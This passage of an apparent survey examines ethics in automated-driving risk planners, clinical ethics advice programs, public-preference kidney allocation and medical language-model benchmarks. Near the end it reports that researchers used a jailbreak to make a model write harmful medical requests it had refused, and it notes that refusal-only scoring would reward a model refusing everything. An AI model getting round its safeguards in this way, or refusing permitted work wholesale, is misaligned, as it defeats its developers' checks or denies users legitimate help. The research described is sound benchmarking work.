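*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, a 2025 paper, applies similar principles to a system that learns to drive by trial and error. In its "ethical" mode, the system is penalised for the average risk and for large differences in risk between individuals, and in its "selfish" mode only for risk to itself.

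Developers also have to decide how to turn a range of possible outcomes into one number. Geisslinger multiplies probability by harm, but *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares expected value with alternatives such as the worst case and a limit on the probability of collision. A path with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal crash passes a limit of 1 in 1,000, but scores badly if only the worst case counts. The paper concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure and every level of acceptable risk. Developers therefore make a moral choice when they define risk, before they set any weights.

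Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues instead for restricting the planner's options by making braking, rather than swerving, the default when a crash is imminent. This would settle many cases without any weights, and other drivers could predict it. However, a strict rule would rule out swerving onto an empty verge even when this would hurt nobody, so braking needs to remain only a default.

### The German and European reports

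The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, which were probably the closest thing to a domain ethics for automated driving when Geisslinger's team began its work. The commission's 14 members included lawyers, engineers, philosophers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, an auxiliary bishop and the president of the national automobile club. Judging by their listed positions, none represented cyclists or pedestrians.

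Several rules apply directly to a planner. Under rule 5, cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Under rule 7, they should accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission admits that this could go wrong, for example if hitting a road tanker caused an oil spill, but it preferred a workable rule to a perfect one that nobody could program. Geisslinger's planner simplifies further by leaving property damage out of its estimate of harm.

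The commission's rule 2 puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, and rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against each other. But the commission also says in rule 9 that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In its explanation, it compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone. It suggests that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be acceptable if this reduced the risk to every road user equally.

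A planner that minimises total risk doesn't automatically meet that condition. In the example above, it would choose path A and leave the cyclist at the highest risk. The cyclist might benefit from the same policy on other days, perhaps as a passenger. But if the planner regularly made such choices, people who cycle every day and rarely travel by car would usually bear the higher risk. The vaccination argument therefore supports minimising total risk only if someone checks that the same group doesn't keep bearing that risk.

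The Ethics Commission could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only save as many as possible. It also says that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer. This leaves open much of how a planner should distribute ordinary risks.

In 2020 a European Commission expert group published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which makes 20 recommendations. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treats dilemmas as a limit case of managing risk and calls for "shared ethical principles in risk management". The group also demands that vulnerable road users receive a similar level of protection to others, and holds that no single principle is enough to distribute risk ethically. The planner follows this advice by using several principles.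 But if similar protection means that a cyclist should be no more likely than a passenger to suffer serious harm, the planner did not achieve it in simulation, and probably no planner could while cyclists share the road with cars.

### The careful and competent driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, published on 17 June, for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The consultation ends on 9 September (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026), and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027 (UK government, *New consultation on draft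 statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low for a machine. The UK government replies that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that requiring more than international rules do could delay deployment.

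A UN forum for vehicle standards adopted those rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft regulation, as quoted in the UK consultation, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The consultation gives early 2027 as the expected date for the regulation to come into force. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric.

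The British draft has no numerical target either. The government considered one, such as requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but rejected the idea because there are too few automated vehicles on British roads to produce reliable statistics. So neither the draft principles nor the UN's general standard gives a value for R_max. A planner needs a value for each manoeuvre, and this is hard to derive from overall safety. If a car made 100 manoeuvres a day, each at a limit of one in a million, its risks would add up to about 0.04 a year, but the total would be much lower if it rarely came near the limit.

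The draft instead describes how the vehicle should behave, for example by anticipating hazards and being predictable. These descriptions draw on recognisable domain experts. Britain's driving test agency and vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar idea for automated lane-keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter examiner training. Examiners judge whether people drive acceptably as part of their job, though they have no professional ethics comparable to medicine's.

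An examiner would probably reject both paths in the example and wait behind the cyclist. Geisslinger's planner would do the same only if waiting were among its candidates and either R_max were low enough or progress counted for little. Developers could set R_max by showing examiners many manoeuvres, calculating the risks of those they accept, and adjusting the limit until the planner rejects roughly the ones the examiners reject. That would combine the two sources fairly well, with the examiners' judgements setting the limit and general theory helping to choose among the paths below it.

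The examiners' standard is less useful for that second choice. Under draft principle 6, vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and others while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This resembles the total-risk and equality terms, but it applies to groups over time rather than to individuals in one scene. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so somebody still has to decide how much extra total risk to accept to protect cyclists.

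### Uncertain harm and personal features

Errors in estimating harm can matter more than the weights. Suppose the planner has underestimated how badly the cyclist would be hurt on path B, and the true risk is 0.06 instead of 0.03. Path A is then better at any weight above 0.2, rather than only above 5. The Ethics Commission wrote in 2017 that reliable forecasts of an accident's impact did not yet exist, at least not in the form that textbook cases assume.

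Geisslinger and his colleagues deliberately avoid ranking physical harms, and don't decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But a scale based on the probability of serious injury still ranks harms, because a near-certain broken thigh counts as worse than an even chance of death. In explaining rule 9, the commission considers programming that accepts injuries in order to avoid deaths, which this scale can't support. The model's American crash data may also fit other countries badly. Under Britain's draft principle 10, data from human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances.

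The model excludes age, sex and other personal characteristics, as rule 9 of the German report requires in unavoidable accidents. Geisslinger and colleagues say this complies with the requirements of ethics committees and the basic legal situation in many countries. If the car estimated each pedestrian's mass for the harm formula, even that could count as a personal characteristic, so developers would need to use a standard figure.

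Old people are generally more fragile, so a model that ignores age will underestimate their risk and leave them too little room. The German rule also appears to conflict with principle 7 of the British draft, under which vehicles should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. The two are compatible if the German rule covers only the choice of a victim and the British one covers ordinary driving. Geisslinger's planner already uses a different cost function when it has no valid path left, so developers could program it to use apparent age when deciding how much room to leave and ignore age once a collision was unavoidable, but regulators would need to check that the car switched at the right moment.

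### What operators disclose

Geisslinger's team has released its code, so anyone can examine the formulas and change the weights. Commercial operators tend to publish safety results instead. The UK government cites figures from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Waymo also claims 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury, though Waymo supplied the data.

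Hölzer raises the worry that fewer crashes overall could hide a shift of harm from people in cars to vulnerable road users. Waymo's results suggest that pedestrians and cyclists benefit too. These results are more useful than a published weight for checking whether a group loses out, because they measure what happens on the road. But they come from one company. They also compare its vehicles with human drivers, so a planner that favoured its passengers could still produce them if it was much more attentive than a human.

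Companies have said less about how they distribute risk. None of the reports from California permit holders that Martins Martinho studied addressed fairness. Under Rule 12 of the German report, guidance on how to program automated vehicles should be public and reviewed by an independent body. The British government has left explainability out of its draft principles because it thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can deal with it better. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must defend their safety case to the authorities, who could ask how the planner trades a cyclist's risk against a passenger's. Outside experts can't tell whether they agree with the answer unless it is published.

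## Clinical advice systems built from principles and judged cases

In a hospital, unlike in a moving car, there is often time to ask for advice about a moral problem, and many hospitals have an ethics committee to give it. Since the mid-2000s, a few research teams have tried to build software that gives similar advice. They started from the principles of medical ethics, which don't specify how much weight each one carries, and used experts' verdicts on cases to work out how to balance the principles. All of these systems predate the wide use of general-purpose language models and are now of historical interest.

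### One dilemma about refusing treatment

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wanted to make ethics computable, partly to prevent increasingly autonomous machines from behaving harmfully. Their program, MedEthEx, dealt with a single dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment that would help and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

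MedEthEx scored two options, accepting a patient's decision or trying again to change it, on respect for autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence. The rule it learned from a few cases with agreed answers was roughly to try again if the decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or sacrifice a great deal of benefit.

The rule gives the accepted answers about the patients discussed earlier. The health worker should accept the refusal of the woman with pneumonia but try again with Nallur's patient, whose refusal is not fully autonomous. But before the program can do anything, somebody has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest part in practice.

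### How GenEth learns a rule

The two Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, later built a more general program, GenEth, which learns a rule for any dilemma with two possible actions (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). It starts with no list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names its morally relevant features, scores each action on them and states which action is better. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature that is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise a feature that is present in the worse action or absent from the better one.

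The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's. Its rule consists of one or more conditions, each setting minimum values for these differences, and one action counts as preferable to another if the differences between them meet any one condition. The program learns the rule through a technique called inductive logic programming. It starts with minimums so low that every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises them until the rule excludes all the wrong answers, adding another condition whenever this would also exclude a right one.

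The Andersons' worked example comes from driving, where the question is whether an automated system should take control from a human driver. In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist's verdict is to leave the driver in control. In case 2, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the verdict is to take control. The scores are:

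| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the driver in control (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Case 2: take control (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | −2 |

After case 1, the program requires only that the difference in autonomy be at least −1. Leaving the driver in control passes with a difference of 2, while taking control fails with a difference of −2.

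This rule picks the wrong action in case 2. Taking control is the right answer there, but the rule excludes it because it scores 2 worse on autonomy. The program therefore changes the rule so that an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 better on lane-keeping, or if it is no more than 1 worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy. In case 2, taking control passes because it is 2 better on lane-keeping, while leaving the driver in control is 2 worse and fails both conditions. In case 1, the two actions are equal on lane-keeping, so autonomy still decides.

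Further cases can add features or widen the scales. The case of a driver speeding to take a passenger to hospital adds the speed limit and the prevention of imminent harm as features, though the existing rule already gives the right answer (don't take control). If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. Unless one verdict is mistaken, the ethicist has to find a feature that only one case has, or a difference in degree that the scores missed. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the ethicist normally keeps the verdicts and changes everything else.

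After six cases, the rule has five conditions, any one of which makes an action preferable. One is that the action scores at least 1 better on staying in lane, and another is that it scores at least 1 better on preventing imminent harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, taking control to hold the lane meets the lane condition, even though the car would hit the child, and letting the driver swerve meets the harm condition. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, so the rule can't choose between them.

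The Andersons acknowledge that a rule drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might have to do. If an ethicist entered the swerving case, the program would have to tighten the lane condition. But the learning method guarantees only that a rule is "complete and consistent" with its training cases, and the example shows that such a rule can still give the wrong answer in other cases.

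A simple weighted sum would have avoided this mistake. With weights of 2 each for lane-keeping and preventing harm, and 1 each for the other three features, the sum reproduces all six verdicts and also lets the driver swerve. The Andersons reject such sums because they proved in earlier work that fixed weights can't capture how duties interact. The driving cases don't illustrate this, but the refusal rule helps explain it, because the importance of a lost benefit there depends on whether the patient's decision is autonomous. Their better reason is that when GenEth's rule selects an action, anyone can trace the choice to a particular condition and the cases that produced it.

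### GenEth's test against ethicists

The Andersons tested their rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a program's answers with ethicists' answers. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%. The program's answer was never in the minority, and on 17 of the 28 questions all five agreed with it.

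These figures overstate the program's performance, partly because one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, on which the program was bound to give the project's answer. For those questions, the test measures whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts. This is useful, but only the remaining 40% can show whether the rules work on new cases.

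The ethicists disagreed most about whether to try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment, which is the problem MedEthEx addressed. Anderson and Anderson respond that this area is ethically sensitive and that a system is less likely to operate in it. They find the clearer agreement on the other three topics encouraging, and hold that machines should not make decisions about which ethicists genuinely disagree.

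Tolmeijer and colleagues object to keeping machines out of morally contested areas. They argue that choosing not to act is also a moral choice, and that this restriction means losing benefits such as the reduction in accidents that automated cars could bring. The objection is weaker for a program that only gives advice. No one can be consulted when a car has to act in traffic, but if an advice program has nothing to offer on a patient's disputed refusal of treatment, the doctor and the ethics committee can still discuss the case.

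GenEth also relies on people whose expertise is in ethics generally to judge domain-specific cases. The Andersons want rules to come from a consensus of ethicists, and don't describe any of the five as a nurse, a rescue worker or a driving instructor. An experienced nurse might have named features that the ethicist never entered, such as whether the patient is in too much pain to think clearly.

### METHAD's network of principles

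Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, wanted a system that could handle many kinds of medical cases. They knew of only one earlier attempt at an advisory algorithm for clinical ethics, MedEthEx, which never got beyond an early prototype. Their system, METHAD, advises on whether to carry out a medical intervention. They based it on the four principles because the same few factors recur in different kinds of cases and are fairly easy to quantify. They accept that casuistry, feminist ethics or other approaches suit some problems better.

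The user enters twenty pieces of information into METHAD. For beneficence, these include how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that is, and what would happen without treatment. The patient can also use a slider to show whether they care more about a longer life or a better one. For non-maleficence, the user enters the possible losses, their likelihood and the patient's willingness to take risks.

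METHAD's questions about autonomy follow the order in which doctors usually look for a patient's wishes. The user rates the patient's capacity to decide on a four-step scale and states whether the patient is an adult. If the patient lacks capacity, the user states whether an advance directive exists and how well it fits the present decision. The user also states how well any surrogate, such as a close relative, knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient wants, METHAD is supposed to use only beneficence and non-maleficence.

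These facts enter a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a small network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted links. Some nodes stand for facts about the case and others for the principles. Each node adds up the values it receives, multiplied by the weights of the links, and an S-shaped curve converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

aⱼ = S(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the value of node i, which influences node j, and wᵢⱼ is the positive or negative weight of the link between them. The calculation repeats until the values settle. The last node gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

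A simplified network with invented numbers shows how the weights affect its recommendations. Its output is S(4 × beneficence − 3 × autonomy), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the standard logistic curve. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help them a great deal, with beneficence at 0.9 and autonomy at 0.8. The output is about 0.77, and the network recommends treating the patient against their will. Raising the weight of autonomy from 3 to 6 lowers the output to about 0.23, so the network recommends respecting the refusal. With the same higher weight, the output for a young child whose autonomy is 0.1 would be about 0.95, and the network would still recommend treatment.

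Meier and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the experts' verdicts on the training cases, and combines and slightly alters them to produce the next generation. The medical ethicists on the team designed METHAD's structure, deciding which nodes to include and which to connect.

### Where the verdicts came from

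The team preferred the decisions of clinical ethics committees as a source of verdicts. They rejected court judgments because courts consider matters irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because a survey can't convey all the details of a clinical case. They took 69 cases from seven published collections to avoid reproducing the habits of their own university hospital.

These cases often came with a recommended solution. When they didn't, the institute's ethics team specified what a committee would most likely have decided. So some of METHAD's training data consists of ethicists' predictions, not decisions that committees made after hearing from doctors and families. Meier and colleagues say that even real committee decisions aren't morally objective. They aim to reproduce the advice such committees typically give.

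They also added altered copies of the cases, changing one fact at a time so that the algorithm could detect which facts made a difference. For the evaluation, they trained the network on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. They did this with three different divisions of the data and ten networks for each. METHAD's recommendations fell on the same side of 0.5 as the verdicts in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. The results varied a lot between types of case:

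| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

With so few cases of each type, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The overall figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If treatment was the right answer in, say, two-thirds of the cases, a program that always recommended treatment would score 67%. The test may also have been too easy. Meier and colleagues balanced the training and test data by type of case, but they don't mention keeping altered copies of the same case in the same set. If one copy was in the training data and another in the test data,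 METHAD was tested on a case nearly identical to one it was trained on.

At first, METHAD got refusals of treatment badly wrong. When a competent Jehovah's Witness refused a blood transfusion, it scored treatment 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the verdict did. In many of the training cases, the verdict had favoured treatment when it offered a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects, and the algorithm relied too heavily on that pattern. The team reduced the problem by adding more variations in which autonomy decided the case, and the 92% result for refusals probably reflects this change.

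Most medical ethicists think that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment, however large the benefit. METHAD's network can only imitate this limit by giving autonomy a very large weight, and the same is true of the weighted sum that Gros and her colleagues use for cars. MedEthEx's rule includes the limit explicitly, which is possible only because the rule covers a single dilemma.

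METHAD's list of questions also has a gap. It covers how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes, but nothing in the interface that Meier and colleagues describe records pressure from a relative, such as the son in the pneumonia case. They warn about this kind of gap and say that only larger clinical trials would show which questions are missing.

### Why the system leaves out justice

METHAD uses only three of the four principles. Meier and colleagues omitted justice because people disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly. Libertarians, egalitarians, utilitarians and communitarians give different answers, and health systems differ accordingly. Britain's National Health Service tries to get the most benefit from its budget, while the United States has traditionally left people to arrange their own protection. If a treatment might cost too much, METHAD's user has to decide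 what to do.

This is a reasonable choice for a pilot study, and it also shows a limit of domain-specific ethics. Meier and colleagues observe that the four principles help doctors avoid conflicts between theories, but that the same kind of conflict recurs within the principle of justice. Clinical experience doesn't settle it, so any system that allocates scarce treatment needs a standard of fairness from elsewhere, such as general theory or political decisions.

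Leaving out justice limits METHAD more than its designers acknowledge. They think justice has little relevance to most individual cases, but they also suggest that such algorithms might one day help in overwhelming emergencies, when staff face more moral decisions than they can handle. In such emergencies the main question is often which patient gets the last intensive care bed, but METHAD assesses one patient at a time.

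### The published criticisms

The journal that published METHAD also published commentaries on it. In one of them, *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) judge such systems by whether they reach the decision that best fits the relevant values, properly weighted (accuracy), and whether they give patients the reasons for it (transparency). They argue that using AI in clinical ethics is justified only if it improves on what doctors and committees can already do.

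Meier and colleagues are fairly optimistic about METHAD's transparency. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they come from, whereas METHAD displays the weight it gives each principle. A committee that disagreed with its recommendation could look at the weights, decide that beneficence should count for more in this case, and explain why. This would be useful, but a patient who learns that autonomy had a weight of 6 still doesn't know why it should have that weight. Meier and colleagues themselves expect METHAD to remain more opaque than a good discussion among skilled ethicists.

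Demaree-Cotton and colleagues doubt that METHAD could improve accuracy. They compare it with lung cancer detection software, which can outperform radiologists because its training data includes early scans in which radiologists missed a cancer that later evidence confirmed. METHAD learns only from the verdicts of the people it is supposed to help, so at best it can match them. Combining verdicts from many committees might correct the mistakes of any single one, but if most committees share a mistake, the system will learn it too. Even imitation would be valuable when a committee can't meet in time.

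They also object that the training cases are rather obvious. An unconscious adult should clearly have painful emergency surgery that will very probably save their life. It is much less clear whether a child should spend three months in painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, as in the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents and doctors disagreed about his treatment. The trade-offs that are right in easy cases may not be right in hard ones, and training a system on easy cases can't show whether they are. METHAD's weak result on futile treatment is consistent with this objection, although nine cases are too few to prove it.

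They instead suggest training a system on a very large number of ordinary people's judgements about short, simple cases. The system might learn how people respond to factors such as harm, intention and fairness, then apply this to complicated cases whose details no one can keep in mind at once. This would supply far more data. But it relies on the same step from simple to difficult cases that they question in METHAD, and a greater variety of simple cases only partly resolves that doubt.

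Other commentators were doubtful about the whole project. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou call algorithmic ethics "a technically sweet solution to a non-problem" in their commentary, according to its PhilArchive entry. Gundersen (2022), in *Ethical Algorithmic Advice*, gives reasons to think twice. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compare METHAD with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. Unlike METHAD, that model evaluates the character and intentions of the people involved, which might help in the case of the scheming son.

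METHAD's designers replied to the commentaries in "Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?" (abstract on PhilArchive). They separate concrete criticisms of how they developed METHAD from the general question of whether anyone should use such systems. In their original paper, they had already conceded part of the general criticism by saying that they foresaw no unsupervised use. They proposed using METHAD to train students and to give patients and relatives informal guidance on cases that don't seem important enough for a committee.

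Training is the safer of these uses, because a teacher can discuss the program's mistakes with the class. Relatives who consult it alone have nobody to tell them that its answers differed from the experts' in a quarter of the test cases. A case can also seem too minor for a committee simply because nobody has noticed what makes it difficult.

None of these programs appears to have gone on to advise on the care of real patients. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, lists METHAD as implemented only as a proof of concept, and IEAI's *METHAD*, the funding institute's project page, describes a prototype. The review also lists the Patient Preference Predictor, which uses population data to estimate what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Its aim is more modest, because it leaves open whether doctors ought to follow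 the patient's wishes.

### Letting the public break ties

Some researchers have used the public's judgements instead of experts'. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), to which the Andersons contributed, proposes showing people vignettes about conflicts of values and using machine learning to extract principles from their answers. The learning step resembles that of GenEth, which uses ethicists' judgements.

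The best-known medical example is kidney exchange. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a medical match. An exchange finds other pairs with the same problem and arranges swaps, so that each patient receives a compatible kidney from someone else's donor. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several sets tie for the most, so the algorithm needs a way to choose between them.

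Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, asked members of the public to help with this choice. Participants first suggested which facts about patients it would be acceptable to consider. Others then chose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. From these choices the researchers estimated a score for each type of patient, using a model in which the probability of choosing patient i over patient j is

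P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If one type has a score of 4 and another a score of 1, for example, people are expected to choose the first 80% of the time. The exchange algorithm then used the scores only to break ties, so it could not give up a transplant or override medical compatibility to favour a higher-scoring type of patient.

In simulations, the exact scores made little difference as long as the order of the patient types stayed the same, which is reassuring because surveys measure an order more reliably than precise weights. But the scores clearly changed who received a kidney, compared with ignoring patients' characteristics. People of an unpopular type, such as older patients who drink heavily, repeatedly lose ties, much as the cyclists in the earlier example might regularly bear the higher risk. Using the public's preferences only to break ties limits the harm a prejudice could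 do but does not eliminate that harm.

The public probably has a better claim to be heard on kidney allocation than on METHAD's cases. Any of us might need a kidney or have a relative who does, and how to share kidneys fairly is partly a political question, whereas nobody else's preferences should determine whether a competent woman takes an antibiotic. Meier's team covered three of the four principles and set aside justice, which Freedman's team dealt with. Committees had set the priorities in existing exchanges in a fairly ad hoc way, so the alternative to asking the public was not a well-developed expert ethics.

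### Answers that change

All of these methods assume that a person's answer to a moral question is worth recording. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people, in ten sessions over two weeks, the same questions about who should receive a kidney. Only the order of presentation varied. On controversial questions, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They were more likely to change their answers on questions they found difficult or took longer to answer.

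A follow-up by Keswani and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, examined how people reach these answers. In twenty interviews, participants weighed the same facts about patients differently, reasoned in different ways, and often used shortcuts to simplify a choice. Some changed their minds while explaining themselves, and others lacked confidence in their answers because they wanted more information. A model that adds up weighted features represents all of these people as doing the same calculation.

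Suppose one participant compares only the patients' ages and looks at drinking if the ages are close, while another considers everything together. A weighted sum might predict most of their choices equally well, but it would misrepresent the first participant's reasons. It could then mispredict that participant's choices in new cases, such as one where a slightly younger patient drank very heavily. This is also a problem for transparency, because the weights on the screen would not reflect the considerations anyone had actually used.

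A statistical model like Freedman's treats an occasional change of mind as noise and averages it out, whereas GenEth treats two opposite verdicts on the same case as a contradiction and prompts the ethicist to look for a moral difference between them. If the ethicist was merely unsure, there may be no such difference, and a conscientious ethicist could invent one.

These studies tested members of the public, and experts may well be more consistent. But neither the GenEth paper nor the METHAD paper reports asking an ethicist to judge the same case twice. If experts changed their judgements of controversial cases as often as the public, METHAD's disagreements with its ethicists would partly reflect the ethicists' own inconsistency. Asking the ethicists to judge some of the cases again a few weeks later would be an easy way to check this, and would also identify the cases on which a system should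 not give confident advice.

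## Giving general-purpose language models professional ethics

MedEthEx, GenEth and METHAD contained only the moral considerations their designers had entered. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, learns from text that includes medical textbooks and codes of ethics, but also thrillers, adverts and arguments between strangers. Its developers also train it to behave decently with all sorts of people on all sorts of subjects. Anyone who wants to use it on a hospital ward has to adapt this broad moral training to the norms of one profession.

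If a doctor described the woman with pneumonia to a general-purpose language model, it could probably explain the four principles and the case for accepting her refusal. It is harder to make the model check every time whether anyone has assessed the patient's competence. Developers can try to do this with written instructions, with further training on a professional code, or by grading the model's answers against doctors' criteria and working on the weak answers. They can also steer the model towards the priorities of a particular decision-maker.

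### Written guidance

The cheapest method is to put the guidance in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such an ethical policy a constitution, a word developers also use for written principles that guide a model's training. They tested three constitutions on ten open models, which anyone can download and run. One was based on the American Medical Association's (AMA) Principles of Medical Ethics, a code for doctors, and another on the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance on AI for health, which stresses patients' autonomy and fair access to care. The third was a short safety instruction to "first, do no harm".

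Each model answered 400 clinical dilemmas, which the researchers generated with the language model Claude and filtered by hand, and 400 questions from an existing test of medical ethics. The other nine models then scored every answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of the four principles. The average scores on the dilemmas were:

| Guidance | All four principles | Justice only | Lowest-scoring model, all four |
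|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| AMA | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| WHO | 1.73 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Do no harm | 1.65 | 1.33 | 1.45 |

Eight of the ten models got their best overall score with the WHO guidance. But the guidance lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25 and made the model worse on all four principles. Its small size doesn't explain this, because the even smaller MiMo-7B improved on all four.

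The instruction to do no harm also reduced the score for autonomy in eight of the ten models, and it raised the score for non-maleficence in only five. A doctor who thinks only about avoiding harm can become paternalistic, and the instruction may have had a similar effect on the models.

These scores depend heavily on the criteria, which mostly reward an answer for bringing up a consideration. The WHO guidance stresses autonomy and access, and the scores for autonomy and justice moved the most, so the models may just have repeated considerations from the prompt. An answer about the woman with pneumonia that sensibly ignored the distribution of resources would lose points for justice. Yang and colleagues checked the scores against the ratings of three human annotators and found fairly close agreement, but they don't describe the annotators as doctors or ethicists.

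They recommend choosing the guidance separately for each model and rejecting any text that lowers the score for any principle by more than 0.1. Testing the guidance on 30 dilemmas led to the same choice as testing it on the full 400 about nine times in ten. Choosing separately for each model is good advice, whatever the faults of the criteria, because a hospital that replaces its model can't assume the old instructions will work on the new one.

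Whoever writes a prompt also has to decide which role the model should fill. The AMA's principles are for doctors, and one of them allows a doctor to choose whom to serve except in emergencies, which makes little sense for software. A model can also go wrong by acting too much like a doctor. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions covering five kinds of risk, one of which is the unlicensed practice of medicine. Guidance written for health AI, like the WHO's, avoids this confusion of roles.

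### Training on a professional code

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *MedSafetyBench*, made such a set from the nine AMA principles. GPT-4 wrote 900 requests that would violate them, such as asking how a doctor could emotionally manipulate a patient into agreeing to unnecessary surgery. Llama-2 refused to write any, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a string of text that defeats a model's safety training, to get another 900 from it. GPT-4 then wrote a refusal of each request with a short explanation, and the researchers edited the inadequate ones.

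Twenty-five doctors each looked at 25 of the requests, and Han and colleagues say the doctors' answers confirm that the requests violate the principles. But together the doctors saw at most 625 of the 1,800 requests, or about a third.

The researchers used half of the examples for testing. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (complete compliance). Medical models averaged between 1.90 and 2.98 on GPT-4's requests, and were more compliant than general models with safety training. Developers had built the medical models on general models that also lacked safety training, so this result doesn't show that medical training made them more compliant. According to Han and colleagues, fine-tuning on the other half of the examples made medical models safer and preserved their medical performance. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current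 models.

The method's main weakness is that it reduces a professional code to a list of things to refuse, so a model that refused all requests would get a perfect score. The AMA also expects doctors to make relevant information available to patients and to support access to care for everyone, and a model could refuse every harmful request without doing either.

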